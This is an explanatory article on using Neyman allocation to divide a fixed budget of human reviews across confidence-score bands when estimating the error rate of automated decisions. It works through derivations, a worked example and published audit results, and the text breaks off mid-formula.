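# Neyman allocation of audit effort across model confidence bands

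## What does an audit of automated decisions measure, and why sort cases by confidence?

Neyman allocation is a rule from survey statistics for dividing a fixed number of observations among the groups in a population. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934. Each group gets observations in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its members vary. No other division of the same total estimates the population's average more precisely.

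An organisation that lets a model make decisions with no human involved, such as paying an insurance claim or leaving a social media post up, wants to know what share of those decisions is wrong. It has the budget for people to check perhaps one in a hundred, and each check is called a *review*. Many models also give each decision a *confidence score*, which is a number for how likely the decision is to be right, so 0.97 means a 97% chance. The organisation can sort its decisions by score and cut the list at a few points to form *bands*, which survey statisticians call strata. The *allocation* is the number of reviews each band gets, and Neyman's rule is one way to choose it.

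### Errors that nobody sees

When a model resolves a case automatically, normally nobody looks at it again, and the organisation's records look the same whether the decision was right or wrong. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's published moderation figures to argue that counts of what a system did cannot show how well it performed, so somebody has to judge its decisions. In the mathematical model in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), every decision has an error indicator, 0 or 1, which the organisation observes only if an auditor reviews that decision.

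Some organisations are legally required to publish an error rate. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires providers to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, Article 15(1)(e) requires the report to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The article doesn't specify how to measure these indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since added a template, compulsory from 1 July 2025, with rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. Providers must also describe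 how they calculated the figures, but they can choose the sample.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight large platforms reported in the first round. Most are close to perfect, but Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 with a recall of 0.52, and YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 with a recall of 0.0015 for user content. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its automated systems caught fewer than two in every thousand rule-breaking items but were right about 99% of the time.

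Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, had already shown that such pairs are possible. They built a keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter decided nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was still high because most comments are harmless, and leaving a harmless comment up counts as a correct decision. Measuring recall requires looking for toxic comments among those the filter left up, and there are far too many of those to read. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the reporting duty as a statistical estimation problem, in which people label a sample and the rest is inferred from it. A plain error rate, the simplest thing an audit can measure, has to be estimated in the same way. An organisation that cares much more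 about one kind of mistake than another will want a different target, but it will face the same difficulty.

Appeals provide reviews only of the decisions that people contest, which are mostly ones they think are wrong. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through internal complaints. That 30% is therefore no guide to the error rate among uncontested decisions.

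### What the reviewed cases establish by themselves

Suppose a model decides 100,000 cases with the following true error rates, which a real auditor would not know in advance.

| Confidence score | Decisions | Band weight $W_h$ | Band error rate $p_h$ | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | 60,000 | 0.60 | 1% | 600 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 4% | 800 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 10% | 1,000 |
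| 0.80 to 0.90 | 6,000 | 0.06 | 20% | 1,200 |
| under 0.80 | 4,000 | 0.04 | 35% | 1,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.00 | 5% | 5,000 |

The *band weight* $W_h$ is the share of all automated decisions that fall in band $h$, and the *band error rate* $p_h$ is the share of that band's decisions that are wrong.

Reviewing only the cases about which the model is least sure is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it provides no evidence about the rest. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions and reviews only the 10,000 that scored under 0.90. It finds 2,600 mistakes. The other 90,000 decisions contain 2,400 more, nearly half of the total. If the organisation publishes the 26% error rate among the reviewed cases, it overstates the true rate of 5% about fivefold. If it assumes that the unreviewed decisions are all correct, it publishes 2.6%, about half the true rate.

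Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how much a set of reviewed cases establishes with no further assumption. They state the result for accuracy; the version below is its mirror image for errors. Let $f_h$ be the fraction of band $h$ that people have reviewed and $m_h$ the error rate among those reviewed cases. The overall error rate $p$ then satisfies

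$$\sum_h W_h f_h m_h \;\le\; p \;\le\; \sum_h W_h\,(f_h m_h + 1 - f_h).$$

The left side is the error rate if every unreviewed decision is right, and the right side is the error rate if they are all wrong. Choi and colleagues call these *identification bounds*. The distance between them is the unreviewed share of the population. For the policy of reviewing every case with confidence under 0.90, the bounds are 2.6% and 92.6%.

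Nobody would believe 92.6%, but only because the model gave those cases high scores, and the audit was supposed to test whether high scores deserve trust.

A much smaller audit, of 200 cases from each band (1,000 in all), can be far more informative than the larger one if the organisation picks the cases at random, because it can then draw conclusions about the unreviewed cases in a band from the reviewed ones. On average the smaller audit finds 140 mistakes, and its bounds run from 0.14% to 99.14%, wider than those of the larger audit. The bounds are so wide because they hold however the organisation picked the cases, and so make no use of random selection.

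Randomly checking some confident cases is useful even when the aim is to catch mistakes rather than count them. One procedure in the paper by Gibbs and colleagues reviews every decision below a moving threshold and spot-checks the decisions above it with a small probability $\gamma$. It is guaranteed to keep the share of errors that escape review within a certain margin of a chosen target. That margin contains the term $1/\gamma$, so it grows without limit as the spot-check rate approaches zero, which makes the guarantee worthless.

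### The weighted estimate

In *simple random sampling*, every possible set of $n$ cases has the same chance of selection. Suppose that the organisation draws a simple random sample of $n_h$ cases from each band, separately, and has people review them. Write $\hat p_h$ for the error rate in the sample from band $h$. The weighted estimate of the overall error rate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

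The weights need no estimating, since the organisation can count the decisions in each band from its own logs.

Leaving the weights out is an easy mistake and an expensive one. With 200 reviews per band, the expected numbers of mistakes are 2, 8, 20, 40 and 70. That makes 140 in 1,000 reviews, so the unweighted average would be expected to give 14%, when the truth is 5%. The lowest band holds 4% of the decisions and took 20% of the reviews. With the weights, the same expected results give

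$$0.6(1\%) + 0.2(4\%) + 0.1(10\%) + 0.06(20\%) + 0.04(35\%) = 5\%.$$

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over all the samples the organisation might have drawn equals the true value. The weighted estimate is unbiased. Within a band of $N_h$ decisions, each decision has the same chance of review, $n_h/N_h$, so the sample error rate $\hat p_h$ equals $p_h$ on average. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the weighted estimate averages to $\sum_h W_h p_h$, the overall error rate.

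The argument assumes that the organisation reviews at least one case in every band, selects cases at random within each band, and fixes the allocation before seeing any verdicts. If early verdicts affect how later reviews are allocated, the estimate needs an adjustment. The argument holds whether the allocation is equal, proportional to band size or poorly chosen.

The estimate also stays unbiased when the confidence scores are poor, because no step of the proof uses a score's numerical value. The scores only sort the decisions into bands, and a bad sorting makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. Wei and colleagues say that a poor classifier for sorting social media posts may likewise force the platform to pay for more labels, but cannot introduce bias, because a human makes the final judgement. Scores are *calibrated* when they agree with observed rates of correctness,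 so that about 97% of the decisions with scores near 0.97 are right. The invented population is roughly calibrated, if a little overconfident, but real models can be much worse. Choi and colleagues asked eight models for their confidence on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and every model was overconfident on average. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model.

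Choi and colleagues also checked this by simulation. They took GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known solutions, hid the solutions, and repeated the audit 5,000 times for each combination of budget and allocation. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%, and the average estimate was very close to that for every combination.

Reviewers' mistakes can bias the estimate. The proof assumes that every verdict is correct, and Choi and colleagues derive what happens when some are wrong. Suppose that reviewers miss one mistake in ten and wrongly object to 1% of the correct decisions. An audit of the invented population would then give 5.45% on average (0.9 × 5% plus 0.01 × 95%), and more reviews by the same people would not bring that average closer to the true rate of 5%.

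### How far off one audit may be

Unbiasedness concerns the average over many possible samples, and an organisation draws only one. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample: it is the standard deviation of the estimate across all the samples that the organisation might have drawn. In an audit of reasonable size, roughly 95% of those samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth. The square of the standard error is the variance, and for the weighted estimate it is

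$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

Here $S_h$ is the *band standard deviation*, which measures how much the verdicts vary within band $h$. For right-or-wrong verdicts, $S_h^2$ is almost exactly $p_h(1-p_h)$. It is largest when half of the band's decisions are wrong and falls to zero when they are all right or all wrong, in which case reviewing one decision would reveal the verdict on all of them.

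The factor in brackets is the *finite-population correction*. Reviewers never check the same case twice, so each review shrinks the part of the band that remains unknown. If they check the whole band, nothing remains unknown and the factor is zero. With 200 reviews it is 0.997 in the band of 60,000 and 0.95 in the band of 4,000. Dropping it for the invented population raises the standard error from 0.586 to 0.589 percentage points. The correction is safe to ignore when reviews cover only a few per cent of each band.

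An audit with 200 reviews per band has a standard error of about 0.59 points, so most such audits would estimate an error rate between 3.8% and 6.2%. A simple random sample of 1,000 cases from the whole population has a standard error of 0.69 points.

The difference arises because the number of low-scoring cases in a sample from the whole population varies by chance, and banding removes that variation. These cases are wrong far more often than the rest, so a sample with too many of them overstates the error rate. The weighted estimate counts each band at its true share of the population, which leaves only the chance variation within bands. Bands of any kind would keep the estimate unbiased, but bands by customer surname would not make it more precise, because error rates presumably differ little between surnames. Confidence scores are useful because they tend to separate decisions with different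 error rates, and the model has already produced them.

Even with good bands, the gain depends on how many reviews each band gets. In the equal split, the top band produces 52% of the variance despite having the lowest error rate, because the formula squares its weight. The lowest band produces 5%. Moving 100 reviews from the lowest band to the top one would cut the standard error from 0.59 to 0.55 points.

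## How many cases should be reviewed in each band?

Starting from an equal split, moving 100 reviews from the lowest band to the top one made the estimate more precise. An organisation could keep moving reviews between bands until no further move helped, and Neyman's rule gives the allocation it would reach.

### Deriving the rule

Multiplying out the finite-population correction splits the variance of the weighted estimate into two parts:

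$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}\;-\;\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{N_h}.$$

The second part doesn't contain $n_h$, so it is the same for every allocation. The best allocation therefore makes the first part as small as possible, given that the $n_h$ must add up to a fixed total $n$.

One more review in band $h$ lowers the first part by roughly $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$, so each extra review in a band helps less than the one before. Under the equal split, an extra review lowers the first part nearly ten times as much in the top band as in the lowest. Moving reviews to higher bands narrows this gap, and is worthwhile until an extra review would help equally in every band.

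The method of Lagrange multipliers turns that condition into a formula. Add $\lambda(\sum_h n_h - n)$ to the first part, where $\lambda$ is an unknown constant, and set the derivative with respect to each $n_h$ to zero:

$$-\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h^2}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h=\frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for all bands, $n_h$ is proportional to $W_hS_h$. The requirement that the $n_h$ add up to $n$ fixes the constant, which gives Neyman allocation:

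$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k}.$$

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that this is the minimum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does:

$$\Big(\sum_h W_hS_h\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_h \frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{n_h}}\cdot\sqrt{n_h}\Big)^2\;\le\;\Big(\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}\Big)\Big(\sum_h n_h\Big).$$

The last factor is $n$, so no allocation can bring the first part of the variance below $(\sum_h W_hS_h)^2/n$. It equals this bound exactly when $W_hS_h/\sqrt{n_h}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_h}$, which means that $n_h$ is proportional to $W_hS_h$, as in Neyman allocation.

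Neyman was not the first to find the formula. The Russian statistician Aleksandr Tschuprow (also spelled Chuprov) published it in 1923, and he derived it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, according to Seneta in *Chuprov, Aleksander Aleksandrovich*. It was easy to overlook in a long paper about something more general. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, say they had to search for it even though they knew it was there. Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, mentions an earlier version by Gram in 1883.

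Neyman came to the problem in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) through a survey of the Polish working class. Workers made up much of the population in some districts and almost none in others, so he saw no sense in sampling the same percentage of both. In 1952 he acknowledged that Tschuprow had solved the problem first and said he regretted having missed it. Fienberg and Tanur think the 1934 paper was more influential than Tschuprow's work because it also brought together the scattered theory of sampling and argued for random selection over hand-picked samples.

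### Error rates and standard deviations

For a right-or-wrong verdict, the band standard deviation follows from the error rate alone. Record each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0, so that the average verdict in a band is its error rate $p_h$. A share $p_h$ of the verdicts then lies at a distance $1-p_h$ from the average, and the remaining $1-p_h$ lies at a distance $p_h$. The average squared distance is

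$$p_h(1-p_h)^2+(1-p_h)p_h^2=p_h(1-p_h),$$

and $S_h$ is its square root. (Survey statisticians divide by $N_h-1$ instead of $N_h$ when they average, which changes $S_h$ by about one part in 8,000 in a band of 4,000 decisions.)

Dividing the allocation formula by the band's size shows that the *review rate*, the share of a band's decisions that people check, should be proportional to $S_h$. When errors are rare, $1-p_h$ is close to 1, so $S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$. A tenfold difference between two low error rates therefore justifies only about a threefold difference in review rate. For example, error rates of 1% and 10% give standard deviations of 0.0995 and 0.3.

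The difference matters even less at higher error rates. $S_h$ is 0.40 for a band where a fifth of the decisions are wrong and 0.50 for a band where half are, so the second band needs a review rate only a quarter higher. $S_h$ falls again once the error rate passes one half, so a band with a 90% error rate needs the same review rate as one with a 10% error rate.

### The invented population with 1,000 reviews

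For the 100,000 decisions introduced earlier, the calculation runs as follows.

| Confidence score | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_hS_h$ | Reviews | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.0597 | 347 | 0.58% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.0392 | 228 | 1.14% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.0300 | 174 | 1.74% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.400 | 0.0240 | 140 | 2.33% |
| under 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.477 | 0.0191 | 111 | 2.78% |
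| All | 1.00 | | 0.1720 | 1,000 | 1.00% |

The most confident band gets the most reviews but has the lowest review rate. Reviewers check about one in 173 of its decisions, compared with one in 36 in the least confident band. They can expect to find only three or four mistakes among the 347 cases, but each one raises the estimated overall error rate by 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for a mistake found in the least confident band. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the sample from the most confident band happens to contain two mistakes or five, and only more reviews in that band can reduce this effect of chance.

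The table shows *oracle allocation*, which is Neyman allocation calculated from the true error rates. Nobody knows these before an audit, so an organisation has to estimate the standard deviations. Only the ratios between the estimates matter because, as Kadane points out, multiplying every $S_h$ by the same number leaves the allocation unchanged. If the organisation believed every band's error rate was half its true value, it would allocate 338, 223, 174, 144 and 121 reviews, each within 10 of the count in the table.

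Four ways of allocating 1,000 reviews compare as follows. The standard errors leave out the finite-population correction, and the counts for the simple random sample are averages.

| Method | 0.99 and over | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.90 | Under 0.80 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 600 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Proportional allocation | 600 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.64 |
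| Equal allocation | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.59 |
| Neyman allocation | 347 | 228 | 174 | 140 | 111 | 0.54 |

Matching the precision of Neyman allocation would take about 1,170 reviews with an equal split, about 1,400 with proportional allocation and about 1,610 with a simple random sample.

The equal split beats proportional allocation here even though it does not use the band sizes. Proportional allocation is best when $S_h$ is the same in every band, and an equal split is best when $W_hS_h$ is the same in every band. In this population, $S_h$ varies almost fivefold but $W_hS_h$ only about threefold, because the large bands are also the accurate ones. With other bands, the order could easily be reversed.

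Allocating reviews in proportion to the number of wrong decisions in each band is a mistake, because it cancels the precision gained by sorting the decisions into bands. Here the bands would get 120, 160, 200, 240 and 280 reviews, and the standard error would be 0.69 points, the same as for a simple random sample. The two are always equal under this allocation. If $n_h=nW_hp_h/p$, where $p$ is the overall error rate, band $h$ contributes $W_h(1-p_h)\,p/n$ to the variance. These contributions add up to $p(1-p)/n$, which is the variance for a simple random sample.

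Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than simply sampling in proportion to size. His own proof shows how much a wrong allocation costs. He rearranged the variance into three terms, of which only the middle one depends on the allocation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the $n_h$ are proportional to $W_hS_h$. Write $n_h^*$ for the Neyman count in band $h$. A little algebra on his middle term then gives, without the finite-population correction,

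$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\big(\sum_h W_hS_h\big)^2}{n}\left(1+\frac1n\sum_h\frac{(n_h-n_h^*)^2}{n_h}\right).$$

The sum inside the brackets is the penalty for departing from the rule. Because it squares each departure, small ones add very little. Using the rounder numbers 400, 200, 150, 150 and 100, for example, would raise the standard error from 0.544 to 0.548 points. The penalty also divides each squared departure by $n_h$, so reviewing too few cases in a band does more harm than reviewing too many. Giving a band half its Neyman count adds three times as much to the penalty as giving it one and a half times that count.

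Neyman still recommended proportional sampling for surveys whose questions nobody could specify in advance, because an adjustment that suits one quantity may be wrong for another. An audit designed to estimate a single error rate doesn't have that problem.

### Whole numbers of reviews

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. For the invented population, the exact quotas are 347.15, 227.90, 174.45, 139.56 and 110.94. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they happen to add up to 1,000. Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, points out that rounding does not guarantee the smallest variance.

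*A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (Wright, 2014) gives an example with three groups and ten observations in which rounding misses the best allocation. The quotas are 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. The usual procedure drops the fractions and gives the leftover observations to the groups with the largest fractions, which produces 5, 4 and 1. The best whole-number allocation is 4, 4 and 2, and the rounded one has a variance about 2.5% higher. Adding a second observation to a group halves its contribution to the variance, while adding a fifth reduces it by only 20%, so the last observation lowers the total variance more in the third group than in the first, even though the third group's fraction is smaller.

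The best whole-number allocation needs no rounding. Start with one review in each band. If a band has $n_h$ reviews, one more lowers the variance by exactly

$$\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}-\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h+1}=\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

Give the next review to the band where this gain is largest, and repeat until the budget runs out. For the invented population the first few gains, in millionths, are:

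| Confidence score | 2nd review | 3rd review | 4th review | 5th review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | 1,782 | 594 | 297 | 178 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 768 | 256 | 128 | 77 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 450 | 150 | 75 | 45 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 288 | 96 | 48 | 29 |
| under 0.80 | 182 | 61 | 30 | 18 |

After the first five reviews, one per band, the sixth goes to the top band, which has the largest gain (1,782). The seventh goes to the second band (768), the eighth to the top band again (594), the ninth to the third band (450) and the tenth to the top band (297). An audit of ten cases would therefore review 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, from the top band down. For 1,000 reviews, the procedure gives 347, 228, 174, 140 and 111, the same as rounding.

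Procedures that take the best next step, which computer scientists call greedy, often end up somewhere worse than the best overall result. This one cannot, and the proof is short. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, the gains add up neatly:

$$\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}=W_h^2S_h^2-\sum_{k=1}^{n_h-1}\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{k(k+1)}.$$

The variance of any allocation is thus a constant minus the sum of the gains from all reviews after the first in each band. With $H$ bands and $n$ reviews there are $n-H$ such gains, and the variance is smallest when they are the $n-H$ largest in the table. Gains get smaller from left to right within each row, so picking the largest remaining gain each time collects these $n-H$ gains without ever requiring a band's fourth review before its third.

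*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives this proof for the evaluation of machine-learning models, where the groups can be ranges of model confidence. The United States has long used the same procedure after each census to divide the 435 seats of its House of Representatives among the 50 states, with at least one seat for each state. *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions* (Wright, 2012) shows that this is the same problem as dividing a sample, with a state's population in place of $W_hS_h$.

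For an audit with a few bands and hundreds of reviews, exact allocation is hardly more precise than rounded allocation. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, compared them on two artificial populations with 507 and 969 groups and found practically the same variances.

The method is more useful when the organisation doesn't know how many reviews it will have time for. Kadane devised his version, which also handles differences in review time, while planning an audit of a government database. He could guess which records would take longer to check, but the total time might have been two or even five times what he expected. An organisation in this position can shuffle the cases within each band and use the gains to decide which band each successive review comes from. Reviewers then work through a single list, and wherever they stop,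 the completed reviews are divided among the bands in the best possible way for that number.

Kadane requires that the decision to stop not depend on the results. The estimate is invalid if reviewers stop because the error rate looks good, or because they look ahead and see awkward cases coming.

### Minimum numbers of reviews

The weighted estimate needs only one review per band, but estimating its standard error without bias takes at least two, because you can't measure how much verdicts in a band vary from a single verdict. Wright adapts the greedy method to such minimums by starting each band at its minimum instead of at one. In the invented population with 1,000 reviews, a minimum of two doesn't change the allocation.

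The minimum needs to be larger if the organisation also wants to estimate each band's error rate separately, an aim that Neyman allocation does not take into account. With 111 reviews in the lowest band, the standard error of that band's error rate is 4.5 points. If the limit is 3 points for every band, each needs at least $S_h^2/0.03^2$ reviews, ignoring the finite-population correction. That is 253 in the lowest band and 178 in the one above it. The other three bands already have more than enough, and dividing the remaining 569 reviews among them by Neyman's rule gives 264, 173 and 132. This allocation gives a usable error rate for every band but raises the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.54 to 0.58 points, about the same as for the equal split.

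### Bands too small for their quotas

The formula can also allocate more reviews to a band than it has cases. With 40,000 reviews in total, the lowest band's quota is 4,438, but it contains only 4,000 cases. The organisation should review all 4,000, take that band out of the calculation and apply the rule again to the remaining 36,000 reviews. The other bands then get 14,057, 9,228, 7,064 and 5,651 reviews, and each has enough cases.

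Sometimes the organisation must repeat the calculation more than once. With 42,500 reviews, the first calculation gives the lowest band 4,715, which is more than it contains, and the band above it 5,931, just within that band's 6,000 decisions. Redistributing the lowest band's surplus raises the quota for the band above to 6,044, so the organisation must review that band completely as well and divide the remaining reviews among the other three.

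Practitioners used this procedure, the *recursive Neyman algorithm*, for years before Wesołowski and colleagues published a formal proof that it gives the smallest variance. Their proof relies on the fact that capping a band's quota at the band's size always frees reviews for the other bands, so their quotas can only stay the same or rise. A band whose quota exceeded its size in one round would therefore still exceed it in every later round, so the procedure never has to reverse a decision to review a whole band.

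Few audits of automated decisions will run into this limit. A band's quota exceeds its size only when the audit reviews a share of all decisions greater than $\sum_k W_kS_k$ divided by the band's own $S_h$. For the lowest band in the invented population, that threshold is 36%. Because the threshold is a share, reviewing 400 of 1,000 decisions would exceed it, and so would reviewing 40,000 of 100,000.

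The calculation needs more care when bands have both minimums and maximums. Raising one band to its minimum takes reviews away from the others, so a band whose allocation exceeded its maximum may no longer exceed it. An organisation that had already committed to reviewing every case in that band would waste effort. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2023) show in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* that a simple extension of the recursive procedure gives wrong answers for this reason. Their corrected algorithm first applies only the maximums. It then fixes any band at or below its minimum to that minimum, removes it, and reapplies the maximums from scratch to the remaining bands, repeating this until no band falls short.

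With only five bands, the greedy method is simpler. The organisation starts every band at its minimum, gives each further review to the band with the largest gain, and skips any band that has reached its maximum.

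## How much precision does Neyman allocation gain?

In the invented population, 1,000 reviews under Neyman allocation give the same precision as about 1,610 in a simple random sample. Only part of that gain comes from Neyman's rule. The rest comes from sorting decisions into bands and sampling each band in proportion to its size, which an organisation can do without knowing any error rates.

### A banding gain and an allocation gain

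The finite-population correction is left out here. A simple random sample of $n$ cases then has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Expanding the squares and using $\sum_h W_hp_h=p$ shows that the numerator splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)+\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2.$$

The first sum is the average variance within bands, and the second measures how far the band error rates lie from the overall rate. Under proportional allocation, $n_h=nW_h$, and the variance of the weighted estimate simplifies to $\sum_h W_hS_h^2/n$, which is the first sum divided by $n$. Banding with proportional allocation therefore removes the second sum's contribution to the variance, a reduction this report calls the banding gain.

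The same algebra works on the standard deviations. Writing $\bar S$ for their weighted average $\sum_h W_hS_h$,

$$\sum_h W_hS_h^2=\bar S^2+\sum_h W_h(S_h-\bar S)^2.$$

Neyman allocation has variance $\bar S^2/n$. Its gain over proportional allocation, called the allocation gain, is the removal of the variance due to the spread of the band standard deviations.

| Method | Variance × $n$ | Cut from the row above | Reviews needed for equal precision |
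|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.0475 | | 1,610 |
| Proportional allocation | 0.0413 | 13% | 1,400 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.0296 | 28% | 1,000 |

The percentages look smaller on the scale that people usually report. A 28% cut in variance shortens the standard error by only 15%.

The least confident band contains only 4% of the decisions but accounts for 58% of the banding gain, because its error rate is so far from the average. The allocation gain comes from both ends of the confidence range, because proportional allocation reviews too many of the most confident decisions and too few of the least confident ones.

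Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, prove a version of this split that holds for any allocation. They study essays and other texts that a language model scores and people partly re-score, but their result extends to a plain average. In the notation used here, and again without the finite-population correction, the advantage of a banded sample over a simple random one is

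$$\frac1n\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2\;-\;\sum_h W_h\Big(\frac{W_h}{n_h}-\frac1n\Big)S_h^2 .$$

The first term is the banding gain and can't be negative. The second is zero for proportional allocation. It is negative, which adds to the advantage, when the extra reviews go to bands with high standard deviations, and positive when they go to the wrong bands. If it is larger than the first term, the organisation would have done better without bands. Allocating in proportion to the number of wrong decisions, the mistake described earlier, makes the two terms cancel exactly.

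### When is each gain large?

Banding alone gains little when a model is accurate, because the gain depends on squared differences between error rates, which are very small when the rates are low. Suppose every error rate in the invented population were a tenth of its present value, so 0.5% of all decisions were wrong. Banding with proportional allocation would then cut the variance by only 1%. Neyman allocation would cut what remained by 33%, slightly more than before, because $S_h^2$ is roughly $p_h$ when errors are rare and so shrinks in step with the total variance. An organisation whose model is nearly always right has the most reason to care about allocation, provided it can find out roughly how the error rates differ.

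The reverse happens when error rates are high in every band. Between error rates of 20% and 80%, $S_h$ stays between 0.4 and 0.5, so Neyman allocation can't reduce the variance of proportional allocation by more than 1.2%, however the decisions are divided among the bands. Banding itself can still help a lot. If half the decisions fall in a band with a 20% error rate and half in a band with an 80% error rate, banding cuts the variance by 36% compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The two allocations are identical in this case because $S_h$ is 0.4 in both bands.

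Neyman allocation also gains little when one band holds nearly all the decisions, because that band gets nearly all the reviews under either rule. The size of the gain depends on that band's error rate. Suppose 99% of decisions are in one band and the other 1% are in a band where half are wrong. The gain is under 0.1% if the large band has a 20% error rate, but 13% if its error rate is 1%, because the small band then accounts for a fifth of the variance under proportional allocation. With 1,000 reviews and a 1% error rate in the large band, Neyman allocation would give the small band 48 reviews instead of 10.

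At the other extreme, the ideal bands in Kumar and Raj's *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* each contain only right decisions or only wrong ones. With real classifiers, they banded items by the classifier's output and cut the variance by more than 65% in several cases compared with simple random sampling. That reduction reflects their full strategies, which include optimal allocation, so it can't be credited to banding alone.

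Gains differ greatly even for a single model. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy on several datasets. Banded sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and about a fifth as many on Stanford Cars, but it saved none on DMLab Frames. For banding alone to save nine labels in ten, the spread between bands must make up 90% of $p(1-p)$, so the bands must come close to Kumar and Raj's ideal. Neyman allocation sometimes improved on proportional allocation, but Fogliato and colleagues describe proportional allocation as the consistently reliable choice.

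### GPT-5.5 on exam questions

Choi and colleagues used audit simulations to compare an equal split, proportional allocation and oracle allocation directly. For each MMLU-Pro question, GPT-5.5 had to give an answer, a short justification and a whole-number probability, from 1 to 100, that the answer was right. The researchers cut the probability scale into five equal ranges and merged neighbouring ranges until every band had at least 25 answers.

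With 200 reviews, the root-mean-square error (which equals the standard error for an unbiased estimate) was 4.56 percentage points for the equal split, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for oracle allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, given the model's accuracy of 80.54%. Banding with proportional allocation therefore removed about a fifth of the variance, and oracle allocation, which uses the true standard deviations, removed only about 4% of the rest. That 4% is uncertain by a few points because it comes from a finite number of simulated audits.

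GPT-5.5's stated probabilities have a long-tailed distribution with a few dominant bands, so proportional and oracle allocation both send most of the reviews to those bands. The standard deviations add little difference between the two allocations. The reported errors imply that $S_h$ averages about 0.35, compared with 0.17 in the invented population, and no band's $S_h$ can exceed 0.5. A model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong doesn't have the bands with very low $S_h$ from which Neyman's rule could take reviews.

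The equal split did badly for the first of these reasons. If five bands remained after merging, each would get 40 of the 200 reviews, however many answers it held. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 75. In the invented population, an equal split beats proportional allocation, so a rule of thumb drawn from either population would fail on the other. Choi and colleagues found the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro, with more variability at small budgets.

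They also give a reason to prefer proportional allocation that has nothing to do with its average performance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error without using the band error rates at all:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_h W_h^2/n_h}\right).$$

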